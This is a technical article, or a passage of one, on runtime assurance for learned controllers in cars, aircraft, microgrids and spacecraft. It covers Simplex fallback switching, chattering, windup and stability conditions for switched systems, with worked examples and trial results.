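One experiment applied the test to a simulated *microgrid*, a small power network with its own generators. The voltage from a solar unit had to stay within 3 per cent of 480 volts. To measure how early the fallback took over, the experiment replaced the neural network with a dummy controller that kept pushing the voltage up. Over 100 runs, the fallback took over after 127.4 control periods on average, with the voltage 0.46 per cent below the limit. Without the fallback, the voltage would have crossed the limit after 130.2 periods on average, about three periods, or nine milliseconds, later.

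The bound λ does not cover errors in the model, so Damare and colleagues compared their equations with the detailed power simulator. The voltages differed by at most 0.08 per cent in the set-up used for this trial, well below the margin at take-over. The test triggered no take-overs in their performance runs with the trained neural network in control. The researchers then searched for small changes to the network's input that would cause a dangerous command. At most 0.008 per cent of their attempts succeeded, and they report that the fallback took over in time.

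### Checking a complete backup plan

All the tests so far need a fallback that engineers have analysed in advance. In *Black-Box Simplex*, the design mentioned earlier that allows an unverified fallback, the switch logic keeps a complete backup plan in memory at all times. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, set out its control cycle as follows:

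1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback adds further commands to it, which makes a plan that begins with the learned controller's choice.
3. The switch logic checks that the machine would stay safe throughout the plan, and for ever afterwards if it kept repeating the plan's last command.
4. If the plan passes, it replaces the one in memory. If it fails, the logic keeps the old plan.
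5. The logic sends the first command of the stored plan to the machine and deletes that command from the plan, unless it is the last one left.

For the lane-keeping car, a plan might consist of the network's steering angle for one period, followed by commands that bring the car to a stop at the side of the road. A stopped car can repeat its last command indefinitely, which makes the plan fairly easy to check. An aeroplane cannot stop, so its plans have to end in something else it can keep doing, such as flying in a circle that does not cross another aircraft's.

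The safety proof is again an induction. The system starts with a safe plan in memory. The logic replaces a plan only with one that has passed the check, and the unused part of a safe plan is still safe. A safe plan is therefore available in every period, even if both controllers produce nonsense. If the check takes too long, the logic abandons it and follows the stored plan.

A poor fallback can still reduce performance. Even when the network's command is recoverable, the logic has to reject the whole plan if the fallback's continuation is unsafe. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the learned controller keeps full control if it always proposes recoverable commands, the fallback finds a safe continuation whenever one exists, and the logic accepts every safe plan. Few practical systems will meet all three conditions exactly.

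Mehmood and colleagues first tested the logic in a simulation of robots on a circle, each of which had to reach the opposite side. Both controllers planned movements by numerical optimisation, which the researchers cut short to make the controllers unreliable. With twelve robots, the logic rejected the proposed plan ten times and used the stored one. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, where the minimum allowed was 1.7. In a separate test with seven robots, the check took about 1.5 milliseconds of the 300-millisecond control period when it allowed for sensor errors, and about 2 milliseconds when it allowed for disturbances.

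The other trial simulated groups of F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle. The fallback consisted of neural networks compressed from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises one aircraft how to turn to avoid another. Mehmood and colleagues applied it to larger groups without proving that it would still work. It failed with three aircraft when the networks flew without the plan check, and two of them passed within 175 feet of each other. With the check and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest pass was 1,602 feet.

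With four aircraft, both arrangements were safe. The networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them come within 1,600 feet of each other but interfered much less with their direct routes. Fifteen aircraft crossed the circle in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed, and stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

That half-foot margin is meaningful only in a simulation where the checker's model is exact. A real check would have to allow for wind and sensor errors, which widen the range of possible positions as the plan gets longer. Computing time also limits the check. The program simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. On a single processor, that is enough to simulate roughly seven seconds of fifteen-aircraft flight in each two-second control period, and a plan for getting past fourteen other aircraft could well last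 longer. Overruns would not make the aircraft unsafe, but it would follow the stored plan more often.

### Alarms learned from data

Engineers can also trigger a take-over with an alarm trained on data from normal operation. An *out-of-distribution detector*, for example, compares the network's current camera image with the images it was trained on and raises an alarm if the new one is too unfamiliar. The detector does not predict where the car will go, so no proof like the induction proof applies to it. It may raise an alarm over an unfamiliar but harmless image, and it may fail to raise one when the network steers off the road in ordinary conditions.

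Some data-driven methods estimate future states. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) describes work by Allen and others, who trained statistical models to approximate the reachable set. This cut the computing time by four orders of magnitude, but it replaced the proof with a statistical guarantee, which can still allow frequent errors. A lane-keeping car that makes 20 decisions per second makes 72,000 an hour, so a test that is right 99.9 per cent of the time is wrong about 72 times an hour.

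A learned detector may still catch problems that a provable test misses. If the camera software mistakes a tar seam for the lane line, the one-step test uses the wrong position and may miss the danger, while a detector might flag the unusual image. Engineers can safely let either one trigger a take-over, because extra take-overs from a recoverable state never break the proof. However, they must not let the detector keep the network in control when the provable test calls for a take-over. The detector can also raise false alarms, and one that wrongly flags one image in a hundred would interrupt the network every five seconds on average.

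The table compares the tests. All the guarantees also depend on an accurate estimate of the state.

| Test | Inputs | Computation in each period | Basis of the guarantee | Cause of unnecessary take-overs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed envelope | State, sometimes the command | One short formula | Advance proof for the fallback | The envelope omits recoverable states |
| Envelope with real-time reachability | State, command, error bounds | Boxes of possible states over a short forecast | Advance proof and a sound forecast | The boxes include states the machine cannot reach |
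| Barrier-certificate condition | State and command | A polynomial and its rates of change | Valid certificate and error bound | Worst-case bounds and recoverable states outside the certificate |
| Online backup plan | State, command and full plan | Simulation or reachability for the whole plan | Correct checker and a safe first plan | The fallback misses a safe plan, or the check runs late |
| Data-driven alarm | Camera images or other data | One run of a trained model | None, or a statistical estimate | Harmless data look unusual |

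### Trials on small racing cars

The most detailed driving trials used the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car. In 2022, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, had four learned controllers steer the car in turn. Two had learned to imitate a program that followed the middle of the track, and two had learned by trial and error. The switch logic ran 20 times a second and had 25 milliseconds for each check. It computed all the positions the car could reach in the next second if the car held its current steering command, and the fallback took over if any of them overlapped a wall or a traffic cone.

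This logic checked whether the learned command would cause a collision within a second but, unlike the one-step test, not whether the fallback could still prevent one afterwards. Musau and colleagues chose one second because the car could stop in that time at the speeds they used. That reasoning would hold if the fallback braked along the path the logic had just checked, but their fallback was unverified and steered towards the widest gap, along a path the logic had not checked. They acknowledge that the car could enter a state from which every path led to a collision.

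The car collided in 93 of 1,440 simulations, each lasting up to a minute. Of these collisions, 53 happened with the two imitating controllers at the highest speed, 1.5 metres per second. A longer forecast eliminated these 53 in later runs. With cones on the track, the camera-based controller was in control for 78 per cent of the time when the speed was 0.5 metres per second, and 38 per cent when it was 1.5. For one of the trial-and-error controllers, which had learned to lap as quickly as possible, the share fell from 43 per cent to 9.

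The real car had no collisions in 80 runs on a track without cones. However, the learned controllers drove only 9 to 26 per cent of the time on average, depending on the set-up, so this is mostly evidence about the fallback. Much of the track was less than a metre wide, and a forecast that holds one steering angle for a full second on such a track will usually predict a collision with a wall. A real controller would have changed its steering angle long before then. The test was therefore too strict about the learned controller's future commands, although it was too lenient about the fallback's ability to recover.

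In their extended study, Musau and colleagues added other moving cars and compared one camera-based neural network and two conventional controllers, each with and without Simplex. They ran five one-minute simulations in each of twelve set-ups. The table shows how many runs ended in collisions.

| Controller being checked | Collisions without Simplex (of 60 runs) | Collisions with Simplex (of 60 runs) |
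|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 34 | 0 |
| Camera-based neural network | 41 | 12 |
| Gap follower | 6 | 10 |

Simplex greatly helped the path follower and the neural network, but the gap follower did worse with it. All ten of the gap follower's collisions with Simplex happened with two opponents at the lowest speed, where it had not collided at all without Simplex. The fallback may have caused these collisions by becoming an obstacle itself, since it drove at no more than 0.3 metres per second while the opponents drove at 0.5. Whatever the cause, the safety of a take-over depends on how safely the fallback drives. Musau and colleagues eliminated all the collisions with a much longer forecast, but the fallback then drove far more of the time.

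The neural network drove less as uncertainty increased. When the logic treated the model's parameters as exact and had the car's true position, the network drove for 80 per cent of the time. This fell to 63 per cent when the parameters could vary by 20 per cent. When the car's position also had to be estimated from its sensors, the share was 58 per cent with the same 20 per cent variation and less than 2 per cent with 45 per cent variation. At 45 per cent, the forecast covered so much of the track that almost every command looked dangerous.

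Both studies report how long each controller drove, or how many of its commands passed the check, but not how often control switched between them. The fallback might have taken over once or dozens of times from a network that drove half the time. In the conference study, the fallback kept control for at least 1.25 seconds after each take-over, so a one-minute run could contain at most about 46 take-overs.

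Other groups have worked on the same problem of short forecasts. *ReachFlow* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) had already added an online reachability check to a self-driving racing car, with a fallback that steered the car back when the check predicted a large deviation from its path. *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022) combined such a forecast with a long-term safety condition established by theorem proving. Its monitor checks both while the vehicle drives, because a path that is clear for the next second may still lead to a dead end.

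### Changing lanes and finishing the journey

Lane changes are harder to check than lane keeping because safety also depends on other drivers. In *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2021) tested a design called Simplex-Drive in simulated dense traffic. Its learned controller had been trained by trial and error to change lanes. Its fallback used *velocity obstacles*, the sets of velocities that would lead to a collision if the other vehicles kept their current speed and direction. The researchers proved the design correct and report that it stayed safe in every simulation without losing performance, even when the learned controller moved towards danger.

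*Runtime Assurance of Learning-Based Lane Changing Control for Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2022) tests a similar arrangement on simulated motorways in SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator. It also proves that its switch logic prevents collisions, and reports that traffic still moved efficiently at different volumes. The abstracts of both papers describe safety and efficiency but give no switching rates. Both proofs assume that traffic behaves as modelled, which is likely to hold more reliably for simulated drivers than for real ones.

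A more recent trial tested dangers that the safety limits do not cover. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated cars that had to pass certain checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and finish on limited fuel. They deliberately corrupted the route planner's commands, for example by making the car skip a checkpoint while still driving safely. A Simplex system that checked only for driving hazards switched to the fallback an average of 1.38 times per run, but completed 44 per cent of the 108 runs, the same share as the faulty planner with no protection.

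Their own test predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if any predicted step would break either the driving limits or the conditions for finishing the journey. It switched to the fallback an average of 5.43 times per run and raised the completion rate to 73 per cent. The planner in these runs followed fixed rules, so the result is more about the test than about learned controllers. The test also does not establish that the fallback could recover from the final predicted step, so it lacks the guarantee of the one-step test.

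Tsai and Hariri also tried a monitor that checked the same journey conditions only in the present state. It switched to the fallback about 30 times per run, but the car still completed only 44 per cent of the runs because the monitor often switched too late for the car to finish.

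## Why control bounces between the two controllers

In Tsai and Hariri's simulations, the monitor that switched about 30 times per run kept returning control to the corrupted planner, which could then make the same mistake again. Repeated switching often starts when the learned controller steers towards the boundary, the fallback steers away from it, the alarm clears and control returns. The fallback moves the car but doesn't change the network, so if the network still steers outwards at that point in the lane, the cycle starts again.

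Hobbs and colleagues call a design *unlatched* if it returns control as soon as the alarm clears. The one-step test in the lane-keeping car is unlatched.

### One threshold and a short delay

A single threshold is enough to show the cycle. Suppose the fallback takes over when the car is more than 0.5 metres from the middle of the lane, and the network regains control when the car is closer than that. The car drifts outwards at p = 0.2 metres per second under the network and moves inwards at q = 0.3 metres per second under the fallback. Sensing, computing and steering together take d = 0.1 seconds, so the car keeps its old course for 0.1 seconds after crossing the threshold.

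1. The car drifts outwards past 0.5 metres. By the time the fallback's steering takes effect, the car has reached 0.52.
2. The fallback brings it back to 0.5 metres in 0.07 seconds, and the alarm clears.
3. The hand-back also takes 0.1 seconds to take effect, and meanwhile the car moves in to 0.47 metres.
4. The network carries the car back out to 0.5 metres in 0.15 seconds, and the cycle repeats.

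The car overshoots by pd on the outside and qd on the inside, so it swings over (p + q)d = 0.05 metres. It covers that distance once at each speed, which gives a period of

(p + q)d(1/p + 1/q) = 0.05 × (5 + 3.33) = 0.42 seconds.

Each 0.42-second period contains one take-over and one hand-back, or about 4.8 switches a second. The network is in control for 0.25 seconds of each period, or 60 per cent of the time.

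A firmer fallback makes some of this worse. If q doubles to 0.6 metres per second, the swing grows to 8 centimetres and the network's share of the time rises to 75 per cent. The fallback clears the alarm sooner, so the network, which causes the problem, regains control sooner.

The delay also limits how fast this cycle can run, because the period is at least 4d whatever the two speeds are. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the car cannot switch more than five times a second by this mechanism. A log showing 15 switches a second in such a car would suggest another cause, such as sensor noise.

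The table keeps the two speeds and changes only the delay.

| Delay | Sideways swing | Period | Switches per second | Network's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | 40 cm | 3.3 s | 0.6 | 60% |
| 0.1 s | 5 cm | 0.42 s | 4.8 | 60% |
| 0.01 s | 5 mm | 0.042 s | 48 | 60% |
| Approaching 0 | Approaching 0 | Approaching 0 | No upper limit | 60% |

### Sliding motion and Zeno behaviour

With no delay, the car in this model would run along the threshold, exactly 0.5 metres from the middle. Engineers call this *sliding motion*. If the network controls the car for a fraction α of the time, the car's average sideways speed is αp − (1 − α)q, which is zero when α = q/(p + q), or 0.6. Neither controller alone would keep the car there, since the network would carry it further out and the fallback would bring it back to the middle.

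Sliding happens only if each controller pushes the machine towards the threshold from its own side. *Primary frequency regulation in power grids with on-off loads* (2019) derives the same condition for electrical loads that switch on when a power grid's frequency rises to a set value. Suppose a grid has a 3-megawatt surplus, which pushes the frequency up until a 5-megawatt load switches on. The surplus becomes a 2-megawatt shortage, so the frequency falls and the load switches off again. If the surplus were 6 megawatts, the frequency would keep rising and the load would stay on. A lane-keeping network that steered inwards as soon as it regained control would likewise end the cycle after one take-over.

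In the idealised model, the load switches infinitely many times within a finite period. This is known as *Zeno behaviour*, though the power-grid paper calls it chattering. The textbook example is a bouncing ball that loses half its speed at every bounce. If the first bounce lasts a second, the next lasts half a second and the one after that a quarter, so infinitely many bounces fit into two seconds. Zeno behaviour is a property of the equations, and it is a sign that the model leaves out whatever limits the switching in the real machine. A simulation of such a model may slow to a halt because it has to compute every switch.

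In a digital controller, the control period limits how often control can switch. Suppose the lane-keeping logic checks the threshold every 50 milliseconds and there is no other delay. In each period, the car moves 10 millimetres outwards under the network or 15 millimetres inwards under the fallback. The network runs for three of every five periods, so it still has control 60 per cent of the time. The fallback runs for the other two, which are never consecutive, so control switches 16 times a second. The car stays within a band of 2.5 centimetres around the threshold. This rapid switching is called *chattering*, and it is the sampled counterpart of sliding.

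The one-step recoverability test can also chatter. With the earlier condition y + w²/4 ≤ 0.8, this happens when the network always steers outwards as hard as it can and the fallback steers inwards as hard as it can. Once the car reaches the limit with no sideways speed, control settles into alternating between two periods of the fallback and two of the network. The offset stays between 0.795 and 0.8 metres while the steering command reverses completely ten times a second. The car never crosses the limit, so the safety proof still holds.

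### How chattering differs from weaving

Chattering is rapid alternation between the controllers, and weaving is a movement of the car. With a delay of 0.01 seconds, the controllers alternate 48 times a second but the car moves only 5 millimetres. Passengers might feel a vibration or hear the steering motor without seeing the car leave its line. A delay of 0.8 seconds, perhaps because the alarm needs several suspicious images before it changes, produces the 40-centimetre swing in the table. The swing takes more than three seconds, and anyone following would see the car weave.

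The car's inertia also slows and widens the swing. The calculation so far assumed the sideways speed could jump from 0.2 metres per second outwards to 0.3 inwards. If the steering can change that speed at only 2 metres per second per second, the change takes a quarter of a second. With the same delay of 0.1 seconds, the swing grows from 5 to about 8 centimetres and the period from 0.42 to 0.94 seconds. Even with no delay, the car would swing across a range of 2 centimetres instead of sliding, because it has to stop moving outwards before it can turn back.

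A long enough delay can carry a system from one switching boundary to another. *A Switching Fluid Limit of a Stochastic Network* (2014) studies two groups of servers, each with its own queue of customers, that can help each other when one queue overloads. To stop both groups from helping at once, help in one direction starts only after most of the customers being helped in the other direction have left. This rule delays the control when the overload moves to the other queue. The model can then reach both switching boundaries in turn without staying on either, and the paper proves that under certain conditions this oscillation never ends. The equivalent for the car would be a swing across the lane from the left-hand threshold to the right-hand one.

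A car can weave because of a single controller or because of switching. Without the term that opposes sideways speed, the gentler fallback described earlier would make the car weave forever, even if it kept control all the time. Badly timed switches can make a swing grow even when each controller is stable by itself. An engineer therefore has to compare the car's position with the switching record. If the car weaves while one controller stays active, changing the switch logic won't help.

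### Sensor noise and flickering alarms

Control can also bounce when the car is not drifting. Suppose it runs parallel to the lane, 0.49 metres from the middle, and both controllers would keep it there. If each position reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, about 31 per cent of the readings exceed 0.5 metres. At 20 readings a second, this produces about 8.5 switches a second. If the car is 0.45 metres from the middle, the rate falls to about one switch every four seconds.

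Jäger and colleagues describe a related problem in safety filters, whose constraints can repeatedly turn on and off when the state fluctuates near the boundary. Adding a safety margin for measurement errors protects the car by moving the boundary inwards, but it does not stop the switching, because readings taken near the new boundary still fall on both sides of it.

The test can change its result even if the sensor readings are accurate. When the processor is busy, for example, real-time reachability may complete fewer rounds and produce larger boxes of possible states, so the logic could reject a command it accepted 50 milliseconds earlier in almost the same state. Black-Box Simplex has a similar weakness if its check sometimes runs late.

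Alarms trained on camera images can also flicker, because a shadow or reflection may look unfamiliar in one image and not in the next. A take-over that lasts one 50-millisecond period moves the car by at most a centimetre or two, but the steering command jumps twice. *Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) uses a detector that accumulates evidence over a sequence of inputs and raises the alarm only when the total is large. This makes the detector less sensitive to isolated images but slower to respond, which lengthens the delay d in the basic cycle and widens the swing if the network really is steering off course.

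### Stale memory and unfamiliar inputs

A controller may perform worse after a hand-back than it did before the take-over, because many controllers have memory. A common example is an *integrator*, which adds up past errors so that the controller can correct a steady disturbance such as a crosswind. Suppose the main controller has one, and the fallback keeps the car 0.3 metres left of centre for ten seconds. The integrator keeps adding up this error, which the main controller can't correct while the fallback is steering, and reaches 3 metre-seconds. With a gain of 0.2, the main controller then resumes with an extra 0.6 metres per second squared of acceleration to the right. If nothing opposed it, this would carry the car past 0.5 metres right of centre in about 1.6 seconds and trigger another take-over.

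Engineers call this *windup*. For decades, process engineers have countered it with *anti-windup*, which continually adjusts the idle integrator towards the value that would produce the command actually sent to the machine, so that the controller resumes close to where the other one left off. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (2026) considers industrial plants in which a selector picks the highest or lowest of several controllers' commands. It notes that noisy measurements can cause chattering and that theoretical questions about the stability of such schemes remain. But it cites more than 60 years of industrial experience in which well-designed selectors switched smoothly, and argues that good anti-windup usually makes limits on the switching frequency unnecessary.

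That experience applies only partly to Simplex. A selector compares the controllers' commands, so the two commands are about equal when it switches. Simplex instead compares the predicted state with a boundary, and the commands can be far apart at that point. Anti-windup would remove the push to the right in the example, but it would not stop a network from steering outwards whenever it has control.

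A *recurrent* neural network, which carries forward a summary of earlier inputs, has a similar problem but no integrator that engineers can adjust. If the software pauses the network during a take-over, the network's memory describes the road as it was several seconds ago. If the software keeps feeding it images, they show the car making movements that the network's commands did not cause, which may never have happened in training. Clearing the memory leaves the network with no history when it regains control. The early Simplex designers ran a new program on live data until its output settled, which provides the missing history but does not remove the mismatch between the program's commands and the machine's motion.

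The fallback can also leave the car in a state that was rare in the network's training data. If the network was trained on recordings of careful human drivers, the data mostly shows a car near the middle of its lane and pointing along it. After a take-over, the car may be 0.45 metres off centre, pointing inwards and moving unusually slowly. The network may steer worst there, and it starts each attempt from there if the alarm clears as soon as the car reaches a safe state.

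The effects of memory and unfamiliar inputs follow from how the controllers work. The driving trials described so far do not isolate either effect, so how much each contributes in practice is uncertain.

### Safe but stuck

Some switching cycles take minutes and involve no steering fault. Suppose a delivery robot's learned planner chooses a slightly too narrow gap between a wall and a parked bicycle. The switch logic predicts a collision, and the fallback backs the robot away to a safe distance. Once the switch logic no longer predicts a collision, the planner regains control. If the robot has returned to the same position and the planner has no record of the failed attempt, the same inputs produce the same plan, and the robot can repeat this cycle until its battery runs out.

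Computer scientists call this *livelock*, meaning that the system stays active but makes no progress. The safety proof still holds, but it guarantees only that the robot avoids what it must avoid, not that it reaches its destination. Waiting longer before returning control to the planner would reduce the number of attempts, but they would still fail. The robot needs new information, such as a mark on its map showing that the gap is closed, or help from a person.

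The F-16's collision-avoidance system could in principle enter a similar loop. Hobbs and colleagues explain that it holds its recovery manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course, then releases control. If the pilot is still unconscious, the aircraft may drift into another dive and the system has to act again. Repeated recoveries are the right response here because they keep the aircraft flying and give the pilot time to wake up.

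### Which harms researchers have measured

The best-known example of harm from abrupt switching is a heart pacemaker. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* credits the example to earlier work by Bak and others. Switching from a controller that paces the heart at 65 beats a minute to one that paces it at 120 immediately shortens the interval between beats from 0.92 to 0.5 seconds. The paper argues, without clinical measurements, that such jumps can make a patient dizzy and uncomfortable. A single switch could cause this, even in a pacemaker that never chattered.

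In a car, the corresponding harm is *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. In the earlier example, the full-effort steering reverses from 2 metres per second squared one way to 2 the other way within one 50-millisecond period, so the average jerk is 80 metres per second cubed. The same change spread over a second would give 4. A real steering motor would smooth the reversal somewhat, but it would still have to reverse ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour.

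Hobbs and colleagues list excessive actuator wear, interruptions to on-board components and a less pleasant ride among the practical effects of chattering, but they give no measurements of them. In their account of the F-16, one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off and lose its protection. That is one person's prediction, though the system's developers did make a very low rate of false alarms a priority.

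*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) reports chattering in simulations of a spacecraft approaching another from almost 10 kilometres away. The approaching spacecraft's speed limit fell as it got closer, from about 4.3 metres per second at one kilometre to 0.2 at contact. The main controller ignored this limit, and a safety mechanism checked its command every second. Two of the mechanisms tested switched to a fallback, and two adjusted the command. One of the switching designs visibly chattered between the main controller and the fallback, while the other kept the spacecraft at its speed limit.

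The two fallbacks probably explain the difference. In the design that did not chatter, the fallback calculated the thrust that would hold the spacecraft exactly at the speed limit, so q in the lane calculation was zero. In the design that chattered, the fallback steered towards a safe parking orbit, which would take the spacecraft away from the limit and clear the alarm, so q was greater than zero. The evidence for chattering is a plot of one simulation for each design. Dunlap and colleagues averaged 100 simulations to compare computing times, but they do not report the number of switches, the fuel used or the wear on the thrusters.

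Some common measures would miss chattering. Hobbs and colleagues suggest comparing safety mechanisms by how many seconds or time steps the recovery manoeuvre is in control. Every row of the delay table scores the same on this measure, because the fallback is in control 40 per cent of the time whether the car switches once every two seconds or 48 times a second. Detecting chattering also requires recording the number of switches and the time between them.

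Luo and colleagues counted switches in a simulated city where a neural network drove and a slower autopilot was the fallback. They compared a greedy rule, which always chose the controller with the better immediate score for speed and safety, with a rule that planned ahead before handing control back to the network. The car drove four tracks 30 times under each rule. Without sensor failures, the greedy rule averaged 4.5, 1.5, 4.7 and 2.4 hand-backs per run on the four tracks, and the planning rule averaged 2.4, 0.7, 3.0 and 1.5.

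These rates are far too low to count as chattering. On the first track, the greedy rule handed control back about once every 29 seconds. The logic made a decision only when something changed, such as the weather, the traffic or the stretch of road, so it could rarely alternate rapidly. Fewer hand-backs did not consistently shorten the journey. The planning rule, which handed control back less often, had the shorter median journey on two tracks and the longer one on the other two.

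The runs in which the researchers permanently blocked the centre camera are more informative because the cause of the take-overs never went away.

| Track | Hand-backs per run, greedy rule | Hand-backs per run, planning rule | Unfinished runs of 30, greedy rule | Unfinished runs of 30, planning rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 15 | 6 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 8 | 0 |
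| 4 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 0 | 0 |

On the second track, the planning rule handed control back more often than the greedy rule and still finished more runs. The counts are not entirely comparable, because an unfinished run may have ended before more hand-backs could occur. Even so, the number of switches clearly does not determine the outcome by itself. The timing and conditions of each hand-back probably mattered more. Luo and colleagues write that frequent switching can harm stability and performance, and they penalise it in their planning rule. Their experiment shows that a different hand-back rule can improve the results, but it does not separate the harm caused by switching from that caused by returning control to a network with impaired perception.

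## How switching between stable controllers can cause instability

Two fault-free controllers that would each bring a machine to rest on their own can drive it into ever larger swings if control switches between them at the wrong moments.

### Two stable controllers and an unstable switch

The standard example has two state variables, x₁ and x₂, which are both zero when the machine is where it should be. Under controller 1 they change at the rates

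ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 10x₂ and ẋ₂ = −100x₁ − x₂,

and under controller 2 at the rates

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 100x₂ and ẋ₂ = −10x₁ − x₂.

In matrix form these are A₁ = [−1 10; −100 −1] and A₂ = [−1 100; −10 −1]. Both matrices have the eigenvalues −1 ± 31.6j. The imaginary part makes the state circle the origin about five times a second, and the real part makes the orbit shrink by a factor of 2.7 every second. Either controller therefore brings the machine to rest if it runs without switching.

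Suppose the switch logic uses controller 1 whenever x₁x₂ is negative and controller 2 whenever it is positive. The active controller then changes each time the state crosses an axis, which happens four times per turn. Lecture slides from TU Delft give the example in this form. *Studies in Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1995) uses the same rule with every coefficient divided by ten, which slows the motion tenfold without changing its shape.

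The table shows one turn of the faster version. The last two columns give V₁ = 10x₁² + x₂² and V₂ = x₁² + 10x₂², which are Lyapunov functions for controllers 1 and 2.

| Time (s) | State (x₁, x₂) | Controller from then on | V₁ | V₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 0) | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.050 | (0, 3.01) | 2 | 9.05 | 90.5 |
| 0.099 | (9.05, 0) | 1 | 820 | 82 |
| 0.149 | (0, −27.2) | 2 | 742 | 7,420 |
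| 0.199 | (−82, 0) | 1 | 67,200 | 6,720 |

The distance from the origin triples every quarter turn. In Branicky's slower version, each turn takes two seconds, so the distance grows by a factor of nearly four billion in ten seconds.

The shapes of the two functions explain the growth. V₁ is constant along ellipses about three times as tall as they are wide, with x₂ as the vertical axis. V₁ falls by less than 10 per cent in a quarter turn, so under controller 1 the state almost follows one of these ellipses. It starts at the narrow side and reaches the tall end a quarter turn later, about three times as far from the centre. Another quarter turn under controller 1 would bring the state back in, but the logic switches to controller 2 first. Controller 2's ellipses are wide and flat, so the state is now on the narrow side of a much larger ellipse. It moves outwards for another quarter turn, and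 the logic switches back to controller 1 before the state can move back in.

A car can do something similar. Let y be its offset from the middle of the lane and w its sideways speed. For simplicity, suppose the network commands a sideways acceleration of −0.5y − 0.3w and the firmer fallback commands −2y − 0.3w. Under the network alone, each swing across the lane is about half as large as the one before, and under the fallback alone it is 72 per cent as large. Suppose a slow alarm brings in the fallback only when the car reaches its outermost point, and the network regains control as the car crosses the middle. The network slows the outward motion gently, so the car travels a long way. The fallback then pulls it back hard, so it returns to the middle faster than it left. From an offset of 0.3 metres, the following swings reach 0.37, 0.47, 0.58, 0.72 and 0.90 metres, and the last one takes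 the car over the lane line.

### Timing and the number of switches

The growth depends on which controller acts in which region, not just on how often they switch. If the two controllers in the standard example swap regions, switching is just as frequent, but the distance from the origin shrinks to less than a third every quarter turn. Branicky gives a second stable arrangement, in which the controllers act on opposite sides of any straight line through the origin. Each controller then acts for half a turn, which takes the state to the opposite side of the origin and slightly closer to it.

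Switching at fixed intervals can also stabilize or destabilize the machine, depending on the interval. If the logic alternates between the two controllers every 0.05 seconds, the state grows ninefold with each pair of switches from almost any starting point. At 0.1 seconds, which is about half a turn, the machine settles. It also settles at 0.01 seconds, because the state hardly moves between switches, so the machine behaves as if a single controller were applying the average of the two.

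Every fixed mixture of the two controllers is stable, so testing mixtures would not reveal the instability. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) describes other systems with two state variables for which this is true. Its main result is that a system can be stable under every periodic switching pattern but unstable under an irregular one. A test programme that alternates the controllers at many regular intervals could therefore miss a dangerous sequence.

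In 1993, Branicky's *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* proposed using *multiple Lyapunov functions*, one for each controller, to recognise a harmless switching sequence. Each function must not rise while its own controller is in charge, but it may rise while another one is. As the later thesis states it, the remaining condition is that whenever a controller takes charge again, its function must be no higher than it was the last time that controller took charge. In the table, V₁ is 10, then 820, then 67,200 at the moments when controller 1 takes charge, so the sequence fails this condition. With the controllers swapped, the corresponding values fall.

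The proof uses three nested circles around the origin. For any outer circle, there is a middle circle small enough that neither controller on its own can carry the state from inside it past the outer one. In the same way, there is an inner circle from which neither can carry the state past the middle one. If the machine starts inside the inner circle, the first controller keeps it within the middle circle, so the second controller's function is low when that controller first takes over. The function is never higher when that controller takes over again, so the state never leaves the outer circle. This guarantees that a machine that starts near its target stays near it, but guaranteeing that it comes to rest takes a stricter condition.

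### How long a controller has to stay in charge

Branicky's condition requires knowing the state at every switch. A cruder condition needs only the number of switches. Suppose each function falls at least at the rate λ while its controller is in charge, so that V̇ ≤ −λV, and suppose no function is ever more than μ times another at the same state. In the worst case, a switch multiplies the relevant value by μ. After a time T with N switches,

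V(end) ≤ μᴺ e^(−λT) V(start).

The machine settles if the decay outweighs the jumps. Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (1999), limit the number of switches in any interval of length T to

N ≤ N₀ + T/τ.

Here τ is the *average dwell time* and N₀, the *chatter bound*, allows an occasional burst of quick switches. Substituting this limit gives

V(end) ≤ μ^(N₀) e^(−(λ − ln μ/τ)T) V(start),

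which falls towards zero whenever τ is greater than ln μ/λ.

For the standard pair, V̇₁ = −2V₁ under controller 1 and V̇₂ = −2V₂ under controller 2, so λ is 2. The ratio V₂/V₁ ranges from 1/10 on the x₁-axis to 10 on the x₂-axis, so μ is 10. Any average dwell time above (ln 10)/2, which is about 1.15 seconds or nearly six full turns of the motion, is enough for stability.

The rule is sufficient for stability but not necessary, since the swapped version settles while switching every 0.05 seconds. For an arbitrary sequence of switches, though, the rule is very close to the true limit for this pair of controllers. If they alternate every 1.142 seconds, each switch falls at the worst point of the turn and the swings still grow by almost 1 per cent per switch.

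Hespanha and Morse prove that a finite average dwell time of this kind exists for any finite set of stable linear controllers, and for some nonlinear ones. The size of the burst doesn't affect the average required, but it affects how far the machine strays. With the standard pair, four badly timed switches in quick succession can carry the state 82 times as far from the origin before it begins to decay.

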